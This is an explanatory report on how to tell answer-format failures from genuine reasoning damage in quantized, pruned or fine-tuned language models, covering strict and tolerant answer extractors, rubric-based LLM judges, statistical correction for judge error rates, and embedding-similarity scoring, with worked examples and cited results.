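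xFinder made two kinds of error that matter for diagnosis. It accepted responses that contradict themselves, such as one that reasons its way to Europe and then concludes "Answer: B. Africa". Of 1,000 responses edited to contain such a contradiction, the larger version of xFinder flagged 1.9% as having no valid answer. A response like this resembles an answer failure, yet it produces no gap, because a strict and a tolerant extractor would both return Africa.

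xFinder also sometimes answered the question itself. Molfese and colleagues wrote responses that committed to no option, and on one set of science questions xFinder still assigned an option to 67.6% of them. Those options were correct 82.3% of the time, far above chance. The tested model can therefore get credit for the extractor's knowledge, and withholding the known answer from the extractor is not enough to prevent this.

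MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes an extractor with stronger safeguards. MedVision tests models on measurements in medical images, and its published scores count only answers inside a prescribed pair of tags. A second language model now rereads every response without seeing the image or the known answer. It must quote the sentence that contains the answer. A program then finds that quotation in the original response and takes the digits from there, so a number the tested model never wrote cannot enter the results. If the strict extractor already found an answer, that answer is kept.

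Across 18 models, the strict extractor rejected 23.0% of responses on tumour and lesion measurements. For Llama-3.2-11B, the readable share on this task rose from 14.5% to 97.9% after the rereading. Nearly all its missing answers were therefore present in another format, but the increase does not show how many of the measurements were accurate. The extractor used for rereading also processes responses that the strict rule could already handle, so evaluators can check it against that rule without extra work. MedVision reports that repeated runs give slightly different results, so evaluators should save the extractor's output along with the scores.

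Extracted answers are still worth checking by hand. *LogicSkills* (2026), a formal logic benchmark, used a language model to extract answers and audited 100 of them. Another model flagged five as doubtful, and a human reviewer found one clear error and one ambiguous case. In the clear error, the tested model had changed its answer partway through and the extractor missed the change.

### What the gap shows in altered models

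*ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored compressed models on GSM8K with a strict rule, which reads the number after a marker, and a flexible rule, which searches more widely. The table shows two of the paper's six models. GPTQ is a quantization method, used here at 4 bits. Both kinds of pruning set half of the weights in the main layers to zero. Unstructured pruning can choose them anywhere, while 2:4 pruning must remove two from every group of four. Figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

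| Model | Version | Strict | Flexible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 33.5 | 76.0 | 42.5 |
| | GPTQ | 16.9 | 72.2 | 55.3 |
| | Unstructured pruning | 43.7 | 70.4 | 26.7 |
| | 2:4 pruning | 40.0 | 50.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 79.9 | 84.5 | 4.6 |
| | GPTQ | 71.0 | 80.1 | 9.1 |
| | Unstructured pruning | 51.0 | 54.4 | 3.4 |
| | 2:4 pruning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 0.9 |

Quantization halved Qwen's strict score but lowered its flexible score by less than 4 points, so most of the apparent damage was answer failure. Under 2:4 pruning, both of Llama's scores fell to about 11%, so flexible scoring found almost no additional correct answers. Collapse is the most likely explanation, but truncated outputs would have to be ruled out first.

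Unstructured pruning of Qwen is harder to interpret because the strict score rose by 10 points while the flexible score fell by 5.6. The pruned model may have used the marker more often and solved slightly fewer problems. But Ning and colleagues point out that the flexible rule can pick up a later, irrelevant number, much as the rule in *vSkipper* returned 95 from "Confidence: 95%". If pruning makes a model add text after its answer, the flexible score will exaggerate the loss of reasoning ability.

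This problem arises because the two extractors work independently, so the gap is the number of correct answers gained minus the number lost. A better method, used by MedVision and PetriBench, is to keep every answer the strict extractor finds and use the tolerant one only where the strict one finds nothing. Recovered accuracy then cannot fall below strict exact match, and the gap counts only correct answers that the strict extractor missed.

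An alteration can also narrow the gap and look like an improvement. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* reports results for Qwen3-8B before and after it was trained to write shorter solutions. Its MATH-500 score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the strictest rule but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under the algebra-based checker. After the training, the model often wrote its answer on the "Answer:" line in plain text without a box, and the algebra-based checker could not read some of these answers. Adding a rule for them raised the trained model's score by 3.23 points and the original's by at most 0.73, leaving a difference of less than a point. The apparent 66-point gain and most of the apparent 3-point loss came from the scoring.

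### Correct answers missed and wrong answers credited

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers these checkers accept are correct, but that the checkers accept only 86–93% of correct mathematics answers and 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that wrongful rejections become more common as models get stronger. In a before-and-after comparison, they could lower the baseline's score more than the altered model's and hide part of a real decline.

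Exact match can miss a correct answer because the extractor fails to find it or because the comparison rejects it, and the unreadable share measures only the first kind of failure. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern-based scores for 36 models with labels from a large language model, which agreed with human labels 97.5% of the time. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points on mathematics under pattern-based scoring, 29.0 of them because the extractor found no answer. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice questions, 23.3 of them in the comparison, after the extractor had found an answer. Its unreadable share was close to zero, so it would have looked like a model that gave clear but wrong answers. Measuring recovered accuracy therefore requires a tolerant comparison as well as a tolerant extractor.

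The opposite error, crediting a wrong answer, is more dangerous for diagnosis because it can create a gap where no answer failure exists. This is a particular risk when the checker sees the known answer. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) uses such a checker when fixed patterns fail. A language model receives the problem, the known answer and the response, and decides whether the response contains the known answer. This can catch correct answers in unusual phrasings, but it may also credit a number that the tested model mentioned and then rejected.

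Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a language-model checker accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses, while a rule-based one accepted none. If every answer from a collapsed model were wrong, a checker with that error rate would still give it a recovered accuracy of about 34%, and the collapse would look partly like answer failure. Guessing has a similar effect on multiple-choice tests, where a tolerant rule that pulls arbitrary letters out of nonsense will be right about a quarter of the time if there are four options.

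Reading two small samples of responses by hand gives an estimate of both errors. One sample should come from responses that only the tolerant extractor credited, to check whether the model gave those answers. The other should come from responses that both extractors marked wrong or unreadable, to check for missed correct answers. Verma recommends including responses with intermediate numbers, several boxes, units and broken formatting. Anyone publishing a score should also state the exact extraction rule, how the program normalises numbers, and how it handles missing or multiple answers.

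### Scoring the five responses

The five responses to the pencil problem, whose correct answer is 29, show the limits of exact match. The strict extractor reads only the "Answer:" line, and the other two extractors search the whole response.

| Response | Strict extractor | Last number | Language-model extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound work, "Answer: 29" | 29, right | 29, right | 29, right |
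| B: sound work, "twenty-nine" in a sentence | Unreadable | 29, right | 29, right |
| C: a loop until the budget runs out | Unreadable | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| D: nonsense, then "Answer: 29" | 29, right | 29, right | 29, right |
| E: one wrong product, "Answer: 27" | 27, wrong | 27, wrong | 27, wrong |

Strict exact match scores B, C and E as zero. The unreadable share separates E from the other two, and a tolerant extractor then separates B from C. The last-number rule succeeds on B partly by luck, because the last number written in digits is the 29 in "48 − 19 = 29". If the model had ended with "So twenty-nine of the 48 pencils are left", the rule would have returned 48. A language-model extractor would quote the right sentence, but the program would still have to convert "twenty-nine" into 29.

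E's final answer is readable and wrong under every extractor, so the answer wasn't missed, but the error could still be an ordinary slip. Exact match can't distinguish A from D even with a tolerant extractor, because both end with the same correct line and neither produces a gap. Distinguishing them requires measuring the reasoning trace itself.

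## Scoring the reasoning with an LLM judge

Having people read thousands of reasoning traces is slow, so evaluators usually have a second language model score them using written instructions. This judge makes mistakes, some of which depend on how the tested model writes. Its scores are hard to interpret without an estimate of how often it is wrong.

### What to show the judge

The judge should see the problem and the reasoning trace but not the final answer, which can influence its rating. *VERIFY* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to compare OpenAI o1's reasoning about 40 visual puzzles with human-written solutions and rate the match out of 10. o1 had solved only six of the puzzles. When its chosen option was visible, two DeepSeek judges rated its reasoning 0.25 to 1.45 points higher, although the option was usually wrong. A Llama judge rated it 0.15 to 0.25 points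 lower. Since the effect differs between judges, removing the answer is safer than adjusting for it.

Removing the last line doesn't hide the result completely, because A's trace still contains "48 − 19 = 29". In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to rate the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5 on multiple-choice questions. They removed the final answer and told the judge to ignore whether that answer was right, but also gave the judge the correct option. Typos and similar changes to the questions lowered the average rating by 2 to 3 points, from about 89 out of 100. Correct responses had higher ratings, which Romanou and colleagues take as evidence that the ratings are meaningful, but the same pattern would appear if the judge had only compared each trace with the correct option.

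Withholding the known answer also has a drawback. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) argue in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to rate the reasoning reliably, because checking every step is harder than checking the answer. Giving the judge a full reference solution is a reasonable compromise because it lets the judge check individual steps, whereas the bare answer mainly lets it check the ending. The instructions should say that other valid methods are acceptable. Having the judge solve the test problems first also helps, since its ratings are less trustworthy on problems it can't solve.

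### Named faults instead of marks

Many rubrics have separate marks for several qualities. Romanou and colleagues used four, for logical coherence, completeness, clarity and how well the reasoning justified the answer. All four correlated at 0.9 or more, so the team used only the overall mark. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a different rubric and found that marks for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. Only factuality, which covers invented facts, was largely separate (0.35 to 0.61). Marks like these mostly reflect one general impression, so they can't show whether a trace looped, drifted or contained a slip.

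Giving the judge a list of named faults makes it choose between these possibilities. The judge should also quote the sentence where the fault begins, as Kim and colleagues required in their work on silent divergence. A program can then search the trace for each quotation and discard any verdict whose quotation doesn't appear there.

*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* describes a judge with two passes, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. In the first pass, the judge checks whether the working is complete, and in the second, it identifies what went wrong. A judge that does both at once may confuse the two tasks. But all four categories in the second pass are faults, so the judge has no suitable label for a response whose reasoning is sound but whose answer the scorer misread.

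Two of the paper's examples show the problem. In one, a car travels at 60 mph for 2.5 hours and the model answers 150 miles. In the other, Sam has 12 marbles, John has three times as many, and the model gives a total of 48. Both answers are correct as printed, but the paper marks them wrong and assigns each a reasoning fault. Using a judge this way would make answer failures look like reasoning failures.

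To prevent this, responses should go into the "correct" group if a tolerant extractor finds the right answer, and both passes should include a label for sound reasoning. The judge doesn't need to know which group a response belongs to.

### A specimen rubric

In this short example, the judge receives the problem, a reference solution and the trace without its final answer. The labels are ordered from least to most serious, and the judge chooses the one for the most serious fault. It also quotes the start of the fault and gives the trace's result, if it reaches one.

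| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Sound | All the needed steps are there, and each follows from the problem or from earlier steps |
| Gap | The steps shown are right, but a needed one is missing |
| Slip | One calculation or copied number is wrong, and the rest follows from it |
| Invalid step | A step does not follow from the problem or from anything before it |
| Drift | The text turns to a different problem |
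| Loop | The text repeats itself without making progress |

A careful reader would label the five pencil responses as follows.

| Response | Label | Where the fault begins | Result reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound | – | 29 |
| B | Sound | – | 29 |
| C | Loop | "so we need to count the boxes" | None |
| D | Invalid step | "There are 12 boxes, and 12 − 4 = 19" | None |
| E | Slip | "4 × 12 = 46" | 27 |

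Without their endings, A and B are almost the same text, so B is no longer penalized for its format. The judge assigns D a fault despite its correct final answer. The last column is useful for traces that reach the answer and then loop, because the judge would label them "Loop" but still record the correct result there. E's slip would suggest damage only if the altered model made such slips more often than its baseline.

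A good way to test a rubric before using it on real outputs is to write a dozen traces with known faults and check that the judge labels them correctly.

### How the faults changed after quantization

*Silent Failures* applies a rubric of this kind to 30,000 outputs. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered 500 questions from GSM8K and 500 from each of three tests of science, logic and multi-step factual reasoning. Each model used greedy decoding and ran at three weight precisions, 32-bit, 16-bit and 4-bit (NF4). Llama-3.3-70B then sorted the outputs into six categories.

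Correct answers counted as either "no failure" or "hollow convergence", which means that the working was incomplete, skipped or impossible to verify. There were four categories for wrong answers:

- Premise hijacking: the model accepts a false assumption and reasons correctly from it.
- Shortcut collapse: it skips required steps or makes an unjustified leap.
- Overcounting: it reaches the right result and then keeps calculating.
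- Confidence snowballing: one early error carries through otherwise correct steps.

Accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 points, but the mix of faults changed much more. In Llama 3.2-3B, shortcut collapse rose from 44% of wrong answers at 32 bits to 78% at 4 bits, while confidence snowballing fell from 15.8% to 0.2%. The paper argues that 4-bit weights make it harder for the model to sustain a chain of steps, so it jumps to an answer before an early error can spread.

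How convincing this is depends on how reliable the labels are. Two people independently labelled 300 outputs and agreed on 93%, with a kappa of 0.906 (1 is perfect agreement). On a separate sample of 600, two passes by LLM judges agreed on only 71.3%.

| Category | Agreement between people (kappa) | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.852 | 90.3% |
| Hollow convergence | 0.723 | 82.2% |
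| Shortcut collapse | 1.000 | 80.6% |
| Premise hijacking | 1.000 | 38.8% |
| Overcounting | 1.000 | 7.7% |
| Confidence snowballing | 1.000 | 0.0% |

Much of the judges' overall agreement of 71.3% comes from the correct answers. Across the four categories for wrong answers, they agreed on only about 55% of outputs. People easily recognised confidence snowballing, so its definition seems clear enough, but the judges agreed on none of the 36 cases. The paper therefore treats the rise in shortcut collapse as the stronger result and the fall in snowballing as only suggestive. These checks compare people with each other and judges with each other, so they do not measure how often the judge's labels match those of people.

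The rate of hollow convergence, in which a correct answer comes with incomplete working, fell after quantization, although the paper's conclusion describes it as an increase. This result is harder to explain, because we would expect the rate to rise if quantization damaged reasoning.

| Model | 32-bit | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 32.0% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 29.9% | 13.8% | 13.6% |
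| Mistral-7B | 26.8% | 25.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Ministral-14B | 30.8% | 30.1% | 30.2% |

Hollow correct answers becoming wrong answers can't explain most of the 12.8-point drop unless other answers improved at the same time, because the average accuracy of Llama 3.2-3B fell by only about 2 points. Otherwise, either the 4-bit model showed more of its working or the judge labelled similar text differently. The category also covers answers that are merely brief. In the paper's example, a model asked for 15% of 240 answers 36 without showing a calculation, which would count as a gap under the specimen rubric. A falling rate could therefore mean that the model wrote more without reasoning any better.

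The paper attributes the effect to model size, saying that only the two smallest models changed. But Llama 3.1-8B, one of those two, is larger than both 7-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5-7B's rate also fell by 5.3 points, which is unlikely to be chance with 2,000 outputs per setting, yet the paper counts it as unchanged. Nearly all of the drop in Llama 3.1-8B came between 32 and 16 bits, so 4-bit weights cannot have caused most of it. The two models with the largest changes are both Llama models, as is the judge, and a judge from another family would show whether that matters.

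The paper also tests whether a simpler classifier could replace the judge for detecting hollow convergence. It scores the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged outputs that are hollow with the share of hollow outputs that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The best classifier used word frequencies and reached 0.53, while one using text embeddings reached 0.416 and one using eight surface features reached 0.296. Calling every output hollow would score about 0.37, because 23% of outputs are hollow on average. The classifiers learned from the judge's labels, so errors in those labels also limited their scores.

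### Collapse in wrong answers

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for collapse in mathematics solutions by Qwen models. Its prompt named five patterns: repetition, topic drift, incoherence, endless loops and "hallucination spirals", in which the model invents theorems, formulas or numbers and builds on them. Five of the models produced 24,000 solutions, of which 9,644 were wrong. GPT-5 flagged collapse in 5,633 of the wrong solutions (58.4%), and the share ranged from 54.9% to 61.7% across models. For individual combinations of model and dataset, it ranged from 50% to 83% and rose with difficulty.

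These models had not been compressed or fine-tuned for the experiment. If a judge flags 58% of an altered model's errors, that rate may be no higher than usual, so the same judge also has to score the baseline's errors.

The comparison also depends on whether flagged collapses are counted as a share of errors or of all responses. The error rate fell from 51.8% for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 29.2% for the one with 14 billion, but the share of errors flagged as collapses barely changed (61.7% and 59.9%). As a share of all responses, flagged collapses fell from 32.0% to 17.5%. An alteration could likewise almost double the number of collapses without changing their share of the errors.

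The flagged rate may also be too high. GPT-5 examined only solutions identified to it as wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would report collapse in a sound solution. The definition is broad as well. Response E introduces a made-up value, 46, and builds on it, which a judge could call a hallucination spiral even though it is a single multiplication error.

### Text that sways a judge

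A language model can write fluently about a wrong solution, and fluent text makes many judges more lenient. Tu and colleagues asked ten models to judge whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct, both with and without seeing its reasoning. On 500 factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of its own answers when shown the answers alone and 88.0% when also shown the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers when shown the reasoning, dropping from 43.0% to 18.8%.

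An easy test can hide this problem. On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were correct, showing the Qwen3-8B judge the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%. But the judge then accepted 99% of all answers, including about 87% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite mistake and rejected about 30% of the correct answers. A sample for checking a judge therefore needs plenty of bad traces as well as good ones.

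Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The Qwen3-8B judge's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% when the statements came at the start, but only to 86.0% when they came at the end. GPT-4o's rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and 39.2%, respectively. An altered model that adds stray sentences to sound reasoning could therefore lose marks, and one that starts well and then rambles could lose too few.

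Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested whether explanations make a judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or more willing to accept any answer. They gave 14 judges questions about images and kept each candidate answer fixed while changing the explanation. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average rejection rate from 42.4% to 28.6% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 11.7% for correct ones. The judges became more accepting, with no clear change in their average ability to tell the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect.

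Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Warning the judges to be cautious or having them solve the problem first gave limited protection that varied between models. Both experiments asked judges about answers rather than reasoning, but a judge that rates reasoning reads the same persuasive text.

### Checking the judge against people

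Using two or three judges from different model families helps identify unstable labels. But the judges can share a bias and agree on a wrong label, which only human labels can reveal. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, every judge became more accepting when given reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared four LLM judges with expert graders on 224 exam answers by high-school students. The judges had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and analysed each answer before scoring it. Their scores matched the expert's exactly in 25.9% to 37.9% of cases and were off by two or more points in 26% to 49%. When a second person graded 50 of the answers, 82% of the scores matched and none differed by two points.

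The judges did better on model outputs than on student work, so student work is an imperfect guide to how a judge will score a model. On 224 solutions that language models had written to the same problems, the judges matched the expert in 37.4% to 67.6% of cases, still less often than people agreed with each other on student work. An altered model's text may also be less familiar to a judge than ordinary model output.

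Mao and colleagues examined 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26 cases the disagreement was about the severity of an error, often because the model gave partial credit that the marking scheme did not allow. In another 20, the model was too lenient about gaps in the logic. A judge that grades this way would miss many gaps and slips in a reasoning trace.

Looser measures of agreement give higher figures. Pathak and colleagues collected 500 labels from ten people and found that the judge was within one point of them 78% of the time on a five-point scale. Two scores chosen at random would be that close 52% of the time, so the correlation of 0.73 between the judge's scores and the people's is more informative. They also compared the judge with a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. The two sets of scores were almost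 unrelated across all traces, with a correlation of 0.15, but the correlation rose to 0.78 for the traces in which the tested model was most confident.

For a before-and-after comparison, two people should label a sample of traces from both models without knowing which model wrote each trace or what the judge decided. Comparing their labels with the judge's decisions gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of faulty traces it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound traces it leaves unflagged. If the sample includes extra flagged traces, the sensitivity estimate will be too high unless the calculation corrects for them.

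### Correcting for judge errors

With these two rates, we can estimate how many traces are really faulty. Let *t* be the true share of faulty traces and *f* the share the judge flags. The flags consist of faulty traces that the judge caught and sound traces that it flagged by mistake:

*f* = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain *t* gives:

*f* = *t* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

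Solving for *t* gives the correction:

*t* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 15% of traces, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The estimated share of faulty traces is then (0.15 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or about 7%. Among 1,000 traces, about 71 would be faulty, and the judge would flag 57 of them. It would also flag 93 of the 929 sound traces, so more than half of its 150 flags would be false alarms.

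*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and add a margin of error. The variance of the estimate is approximately:

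[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *n* the number of traces the judge rated. The human-labelled sample contains *m*₀ sound traces and *m*₁ faulty ones.

If the judge has rated 1,000 traces and people have labelled 100 sound and 100 faulty ones, the estimate in the example is 7% with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so the true rate could be zero. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity, because most of the traces are sound. Labelling 400 sound traces instead of 100 would cut the margin to about 5 points, while labelling more faulty ones would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

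Resampling is another way to get a margin of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. The analysis redrew the papers and these two rates 10,000 times, so the interval reflects uncertainty about both the judge and the sample.

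### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If the two rates add up to 1, the judge flags sound and faulty traces equally often and its verdicts contain no information. The estimate can also be negative. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 80% of faulty traces and 10% of sound ones, so it should flag at least about 10% of any mix of the two. If it flags only 5%, the estimate is negative, and either the judge's error rates on these traces differ from the measured ones or the sample is unusual.

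A judge that rarely flags anything causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a sensitivity of only about 0.2 for judges of AI agents that carry out transactions. On one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, which is almost no evidence of how many contained faults. The paper also warns against combining rates measured on different units. Its sensitivity was the share of fault patterns the judge detected, while the correction formula requires the share of individual faulty turns. Similarly, a sensitivity measured on single reasoning steps cannot correct a flagged rate measured on whole traces.

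The most serious problem for a before-and-after comparison is that the judge's error rates may differ between the two models. Suppose 7.1% of traces are faulty in both models, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 on both. Its specificity is 0.9 on the baseline but only 0.8 on the altered model, perhaps because the altered model inserts irrelevant but harmless sentences. The judge will flag 15% of the baseline's traces and 24% of the altered model's. Correcting both figures with the baseline's error rates gives 7% and 20%, so faulty reasoning seems to have nearly tripled although its true rate is the same. The correction also widens the gap between the models from 9 points to 13.

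*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an even larger distortion in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38).

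Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removes this bias but requires twice as many human labels, and the result may still be too uncertain to use. In the biology comparison, the separately corrected difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. Using the same error rates for both models could give a misleading difference even when the judge seemed about equally good on both. On mathematics questions, where the true difference was 0.3 points, the shared correction gave −8.9.

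Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts from the rate people found in a labelled sample of one model's outputs. It adjusts that rate according to how much the judge's verdicts on all the outputs differ from its verdicts on the sample. The worse the judge, the smaller the adjustment, so with a very poor judge the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. For the biology questions, PPI++ identified the better model but put its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

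## Comparing the text with a reference by embedding similarity

Embedding similarity is easier to set up than a judge, which needs a rubric and a set of human labels before its scores mean much. It requires only a reference text and a small model, and it takes very little compute to run on thousands of responses. It measures how closely a response resembles the reference, mostly in topic and wording. This can show that an altered model has stopped writing about the problem, but it is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is valid.

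### From two texts to one number

An embedding model splits a text into tokens and computes a vector for each one, taking the surrounding tokens into account. Many models then average these vectors into one vector for the whole text, which is called mean pooling. *all-mpnet-base-v2* (mpnet for short), a popular open model from Sentence Transformers, works this way and turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers.

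The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ × ‖*v*‖)

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

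An embedding model's training determines which texts it treats as similar. mpnet was trained on more than a billion pairs of related texts, such as questions with their answers and paper titles with their abstracts. For each text, the model had to pick out its partner from a random batch. Most of the other texts in the batch were on different topics, so recognising the topic was usually enough. Such training does little to teach a model to distinguish a correct solution from a wrong one to the same problem.

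### Choosing a reference and finding the floor

The reference can be a human solution or the baseline model's own response. A human solution is independent of both models, but it is often shorter than a model's trace and phrased differently, so even sound reasoning may get a modest score. The baseline's response matches the altered model's style and length more closely, which makes changes easier to notice. But it also contains the baseline's mistakes, so an altered model that avoids one of them would get a lower similarity score. Baseline references should therefore come only from problems that the baseline solved with sound reasoning. Comparing a second baseline run with the same references gives a ceiling for the similarity to expect when the model hasn't changed.

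A floor is just as necessary because embedding models use very different parts of the scale. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.111 with mpnet, 0.520 with BGE and 0.924 with DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences. A score halfway between these floors and 1 would be 0.56, 0.76 or 0.96, so a fixed threshold such as 0.8 has no general meaning. A low floor does not show that a model is better. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, found similarly large differences between three models that perform about equally well in practice.

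The floor is the similarity between each response and the reference solutions to other problems. Those problems should be of the same kind, since any two solutions to school word problems share some vocabulary, and their solutions should be of similar length. When Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to 150 words instead of 10, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE and from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa. Only mpnet showed no steady trend. An earlier study by Liu had found that one political group's comments became more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, and this reproduced 81% of the difference between that group and its opponents. Alterations that lengthen a model's traces could distort a before-and-after comparison in the same way, so each model needs its own floor.

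A related check avoids the problem of scale by measuring how often a response is closer to the reference for its own problem than to the reference for any other problem. It should also detect the fluent all-purpose reasoning that *RAGEN-2* describes, because a template resembles the solutions to many problems about equally.

### Why the joined text hides the answer

The simplest approach is to embed the whole response, trace and answer together. Under mean pooling, the vector is roughly an average of the two parts, weighted by their length. Suppose the trace makes up 95% of the tokens and the answer 5%, and let *t* and *a* be orthogonal unit vectors for the trace and the answer. The reference's embedding is then 0.95*t* + 0.05*a*.

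If we keep the trace but replace the answer with an unrelated one, *b*, at right angles to both the trace and the original answer, the new vector is 0.95*t* + 0.05*b*. Only the trace contributes to the dot product, which is 0.95² = 0.9025. Each vector has a squared length of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so the cosine is 0.9025 / 0.905, or about 0.997, although the answer has changed completely.

| Answer's share of the text | Cosine after replacing the answer |
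|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.9999 |

Long reasoning traces fall near the bottom of this table. In practice, a wrong answer also resembles the right one more than assumed in the calculation, so the cosine is even closer to 1.

The weighted average is only an approximation, since each token's vector depends on its neighbours. Gao and colleagues tested the idea on real text by joining ten sentences from scientific papers and embedding them as one passage. The more the sentences differed from one another, the less the passage's vector resembled theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.88. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) showed the effect on numbers using 1,000 sentences about a shareholder that differed only in a number from 1 to 1,000. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had a similarity close to 1, while the numbers alone were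 easier to tell apart.

The answer's position adds to the problem, because many embedding models give extra weight to the beginning of a text. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared whole texts with their own segments using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On one dataset, the cosine similarity was 0.87 for the beginning and 0.73 for the end. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) found that inserting irrelevant text or deleting text at the start lowered similarity by up to 12.3% more than doing so at the end.

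Some embedding models cut off long texts before reaching the answer. By default, mpnet discards everything after 384 word pieces (roughly, tokens), and it was trained on sequences of at most 128. In an average response from one of Zhu and colleagues' compressed models, mpnet would cover about the first 5% and miss any loop that began later. Newer models have higher limits. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2* accepts 8,192 tokens, and Qwen gives a limit of about 32,000 for its smallest Qwen3 embedding model. The scoring script should count tokens first and report how many texts exceed the limit. Long traces can also be split into chunks and compared chunk by chunk.

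It is best to score the trace and the answer separately as well as together. Separate scores prevent a matching answer from raising the trace's score, and a long trace from obscuring whether the answer matches.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) fine-tuned small language models on 11,265 instructions with answers, after replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers with faulty ones. Counterfactual answers had the requested form but the wrong content, such as the three smallest countries instead of the three largest. Irrelevant answers belonged to a different question. For 2,018 new questions, the researchers used mpnet to compare the models' responses with correct reference answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the responses were accurate.

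| Training answers | Similarity to the correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 61–85% (average 76%) | 42–97% (average 81%) |
| Counterfactual, at any share | About 75–80% | About 25% at high shares |
| Irrelevant, up to 75% of answers | 75–85% | Gradual decline |
| Irrelevant, all answers | 3–15% | About 0% |

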